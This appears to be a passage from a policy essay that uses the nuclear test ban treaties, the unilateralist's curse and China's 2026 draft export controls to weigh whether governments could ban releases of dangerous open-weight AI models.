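Neither France nor China joined the PTBT. France had been testing since 1960, and China was preparing its first test. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud because its three founders already had large arsenals and could keep improving them through underground tests. During the negotiations in July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether Khrushchev would help limit China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, and the treaty went ahead without China.

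France carried out 46 atmospheric tests from 1966 to 1974, and China carried out 23 from 1964 to 1980. The PTBT allows a member to leave at three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but none of the three founders left. The United States kept facilities in the Pacific ready for new atmospheric tests but never used them for that purpose.

The founders could accept this restraint because France and China were far behind them and because they could answer any military challenge with underground tests. A ban on open-weight releases would have less of this protection. A holdout could do serious harm with a model weaker than the best closed models, and the leading open-weight models are only months behind them.

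France and China eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as the PTBT required of its members, without joining the treaty. France's last atmospheric test came 11 years after the treaty and China's came 17 years after it. In 1986 China promised not to conduct any more. The members' example may have influenced both countries, but developers outside a release ban could publish many generations of models in 17 years.

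### The 44 states

The CTBT's negotiators did not want to leave out a nuclear-armed state again. Britain, Russia and China in particular insisted on including India, Pakistan and Israel. The treaty therefore lists the 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and all of them must ratify it before it can take effect.

India objected because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, and it resented a rule that pressured it to join a treaty it had rejected. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India was able to block the text there in August 1996. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by majority vote.

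This saved the treaty, but it still has not entered into force. The Korea Times reports that the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, bringing the number of missing ratifications to nine, though it remains a signatory. Kommersant reports that the Russian authorities blame the United States for keeping the treaty out of force.

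The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only if 44 listed states all ratify it, so each of them has a veto. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) mentions treaties that every signatory must ratify as a case where one member of a group can spoil a plan. If each of the 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. For a treaty that needed only three states, it would be 86 per cent.

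The CTBTO works even though some states have not ratified the test ban treaty, because the signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 to build the monitoring network without them. Signatories pay for the network and receive its data whether or not they have ratified. The United States and China, which have not ratified the treaty, host stations. When Russia withdrew its ratification, it said it would keep its stations running. Before agreeing on a ban, governments could likewise set up a joint body to test published AI models.

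### One release is enough

Fallout adds up, so every country that stopped atmospheric testing reduced the total. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 175 tests in the air or under water in 1961 and 1962, while France and China carried out 69 over 17 years. The PTBT therefore greatly reduced fallout even though France and China stayed outside it.

Public access to a dangerous AI ability depends mostly on the first developer to publish it, so restraint by the others only delays it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the least careful member of the group determines the result.

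Bostrom and his co-authors show that a group can do harm even when everyone in it means well, a problem they call "the unilateralist's curse". In their model, any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a discovery. Each wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but each judges this with some error, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

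Suppose the step is harmful, and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for ten developers tempted to defy a penalty, but here none of them needs a selfish motive. The next table gives the result for other values.

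| Chance that each developer publishes | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |

To keep the overall chance for ten developers at 5 per cent, each would have to hold its own chance to about 0.5 per cent.

The model assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they are likely to make some of the same ones because they read the same research and run many of the same tests. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be 5 per cent instead of 40. Competition raises the chance, since a company that expects a rival to publish soon has less reason to hold back. The model also leaves out developers' commercial reasons to publish, which would raise *p*.

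How much a holdout matters depends on how eager it is to publish. Suppose nine of ten developers join a ban that cuts each member's chance of publishing from 5 to 0.5 per cent, while the tenth stays outside. These numbers are invented, like those in the previous table.

| The developer outside the ban | Chance of a release without the ban | Chance with nine members |
|---|---|---|
| As careful as the others were (5%) | 40% | 9% |
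| Eager to publish (50%) | 68% | 52% |

A ban can do a lot of good without universal membership if the developers outside it are cautious anyway. It does much less if those most likely to publish their models' weights refuse to join, as one would expect them to.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, or become more cautious as the group grows. A developer that is alone in wanting to publish should ask whether it has misjudged the risk. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least 0.54 times the standard deviation of the error in their estimates. With four people, the threshold rises to about 1. These measures help with honest mistakes but not with a developer that expects to profit from a harmful release.

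Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy. Readers still needed plutonium, engineers and a test site to build a bomb, whereas a published model is ready to use.

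Some people think the worry about unilateral action is overdone. One example in the discussion of *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a LessWrong post, is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Acting alone can do good, and if a model's release would be beneficial, having many possible publishers makes it more likely that someone will release it. But Petrov prevented something irreversible, so his example does little to justify publishing a model that others consider dangerous.

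### What a delay is worth

A ban that eventually fails can still give defenders time to prepare, and its value depends on how quickly they can do so. Suppose a published ability does the same amount of harm every month until a defence is ready. If the defence takes six months to prepare, a six-month delay prevents all the harm. If it takes five years, the same delay prevents only a tenth. A delay should therefore prevent a larger share of the harm from software attacks, where companies can often fix a flaw quickly, than from an engineered virus.

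This calculation assumes that defenders start work before the release, perhaps because they have already seen the danger in a closed model. If they wait until the weights are public, a delay only postpones the harm. Advance warning may therefore matter as much as the length of the delay.

### Who could bind the developers

The governments that joined the test bans controlled their own test sites and could end testing by telling their laboratories to stop. Most open-weight developers are private companies, so a government that joined a release ban would have to pass rules and enforce them at home.

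Washington and Beijing face the same problem on a smaller scale with the channel they have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A release ban would need similar domestic rules, and each government would also need the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

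Only a few governments would have to agree, though. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are under Chinese law; Amazon, OpenAI and Meta are under American law; and Mistral is under French and EU law. An agreement between China, the United States and the EU would cover most of the leading open-weight developers, so in this respect a release ban looks more like the PTBT than the CTBT. If each of the three made one decision for all its companies, with a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one harmful release would be 14 per cent instead of 40.

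That advantage might not last. The CTBT's list of 44 states dates from 1996, and a fixed list of AI powers would become outdated sooner, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Governments would need a way to add countries as their companies caught up.

Companies can also move to another country. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore when Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. Chinese officials reviewed the deal and had it reversed, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China could evidently still control a company that had left. But officials have more time to stop a sale, which takes months, than a release of weights, which a developer can complete in an afternoon.

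### China's draft controls

The Chinese government has supported open models and takes pride in their success. In July 2026 an industry ministry official said that people around the world had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). Singer and Sheehan argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. DeepSeek's success made Beijing feel stronger, but the weak economy gave it a reason to keep encouraging growth.

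In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examines the Reuters report of these meetings. Two of Reuters' sources said the discussions covered the most advanced models, both closed and open, and that any limits might apply only to future models.

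On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of some models, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin. The requirement would apply to any model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

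The draft would also ban exports of some technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The rules for the large models that need a licence depend on how foreigners get access to them.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access or an app | No control |
| Installing the model on servers abroad | Counts as an export; automatic approval may apply if the Chinese company built and runs the site |
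| Open-source release | Automatic approval may apply |
| Technology that is already public | Exempt |

The ministry cited misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities" as a reason for the controls. It also promised to keep supporting open source, and said automatic licensing would let exports go ahead once the company had registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft would therefore let Beijing review the strongest open-weight releases, but so far the government seems to intend to allow most of them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly interprets the draft as showing that Beijing could cut off the supply if it wanted to.

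The conditions would cover few models at first. No Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by late October, according to ChinaTalk's count, and the largest had used about a fifth as many. Only four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion parameters. But Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The top-ten condition could cover many more models, since the draft does not name a ranking and a model might qualify on a single measure.

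ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. France and China similarly hurried to finish their nuclear tests before the CTBT.

Part of China's plan to expand export controls is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies, including licences for foreign use. It is less clear when an open release counts as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. The licensing rules were still a draft as of 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

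Even so, Chinese developers have become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

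It's hard to tell how much of this the government caused. Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost three weeks after registration began, so the requirement did not stop one of the strongest open-weight releases. Moonshot had cut the model's cyber abilities, but users may be able to restore them by retraining it.

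### The American response

The American government has concentrated on how Chinese companies build their models. In July 2026 senior officials talked of investigating and perhaps sanctioning companies that had distilled American models, and China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) protested. On 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and advised American developers on how to prevent it. The ministry replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). In November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected again.

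These measures could make holdouts less dangerous without anyone agreeing to a ban, because a company with fewer chips and no American model to copy would have less to publish. But they don't limit what American companies publish, and they make Chinese leaders more likely to see a proposed release ban as another attempt to hold their companies back, much as Beijing saw the PTBT.

President Trump has shown little interest in restricting American developers. After his September meeting with Xi Jinping, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

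### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After their leaders met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

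On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would help a release ban, because governments that tested models in similar ways would find it easier to agree on a threshold.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has announced a joint limit on open-weight releases.

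Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that the talks can go much further for now. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals in 1963, but a release ban would make each country give up a way of winning foreign users, and the PTBT required no comparable sacrifice.

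### State control and national rivalry

China's draft can support either view of the nuclear precedent. On the hopeful view, it makes restraining AI releases more like restraining nuclear tests, because a government that can license its companies' releases can also make commitments on their behalf. China and the United States would share an interest in keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, whichever country developed them. China's limit of 10²⁶ operations is also the threshold in California's SB 53 and originally came from a 2023 US executive order. The ministry says it took international practice into account.

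On the sceptical view, a government that controls releases will use that control for national advantage. Open models give China influence abroad, so Beijing could approve a release that a cautious company would have withheld. It could also keep the best models at home to protect Chinese companies' technology, then publish them when an American rival began to gain users. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards cyber abilities as "strategic assets", which governments guard for reasons other than concern for other countries' safety.

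The ministry's fear of misuse seems genuine, since the draft's bans cover the tools most useful for attacking critical systems. But the promise of automatic approval for open-source technology suggests that the ministry doesn't want to give up the influence that open models bring. Controls adopted for national reasons might still reduce dangerous releases for a while, but other governments could not count on them to last.

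A workable agreement would probably need to take effect only after certain countries had ratified it. Under the PTBT, a country that stopped atmospheric tests reduced fallout even if others continued, so three ratifications were enough to start. But a country that withheld its models while another published equivalent ones would lose users and gain little safety. It would want assurance that the others would join too, and the CTBT's list of 44 required ratifiers was meant to provide this. A shorter list, covering only the governments whose companies could publish a model above the threshold, would give that assurance while allowing far fewer countries to block the agreement.

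### What would settle it

The clearest evidence will come from how China applies its final rules. If it refuses or delays a licence for a leading open-weight model because of the danger, even though American companies are publishing similar models, that will show that competition does not always prevent restraint. If it approves every open release automatically, other governments will learn very little from the licences about its willingness to restrain its companies. The United States would face the same choice if an American company wanted to publish a model that officials considered dangerous and a Chinese competitor was about to do the same.

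Researchers could also measure what restraint achieves while some developers remain outside a ban. When a developer withholds a model because of a dangerous ability, researchers could record how long it takes someone else to publish a model with that ability, and what defenders accomplish in the meantime. If defenders usually have time to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit, a ban would be worth having even with holdouts. If equivalent weights usually appear within weeks, only an agreement that included nearly every capable developer would do much good.

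Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An agreement to test the same published models and compare the results would not require either country to give up a release. The comparison would show whether their experts could agree on which models are dangerous. Unless the experts could agree on that, the two countries could not agree on whom a ban should cover.
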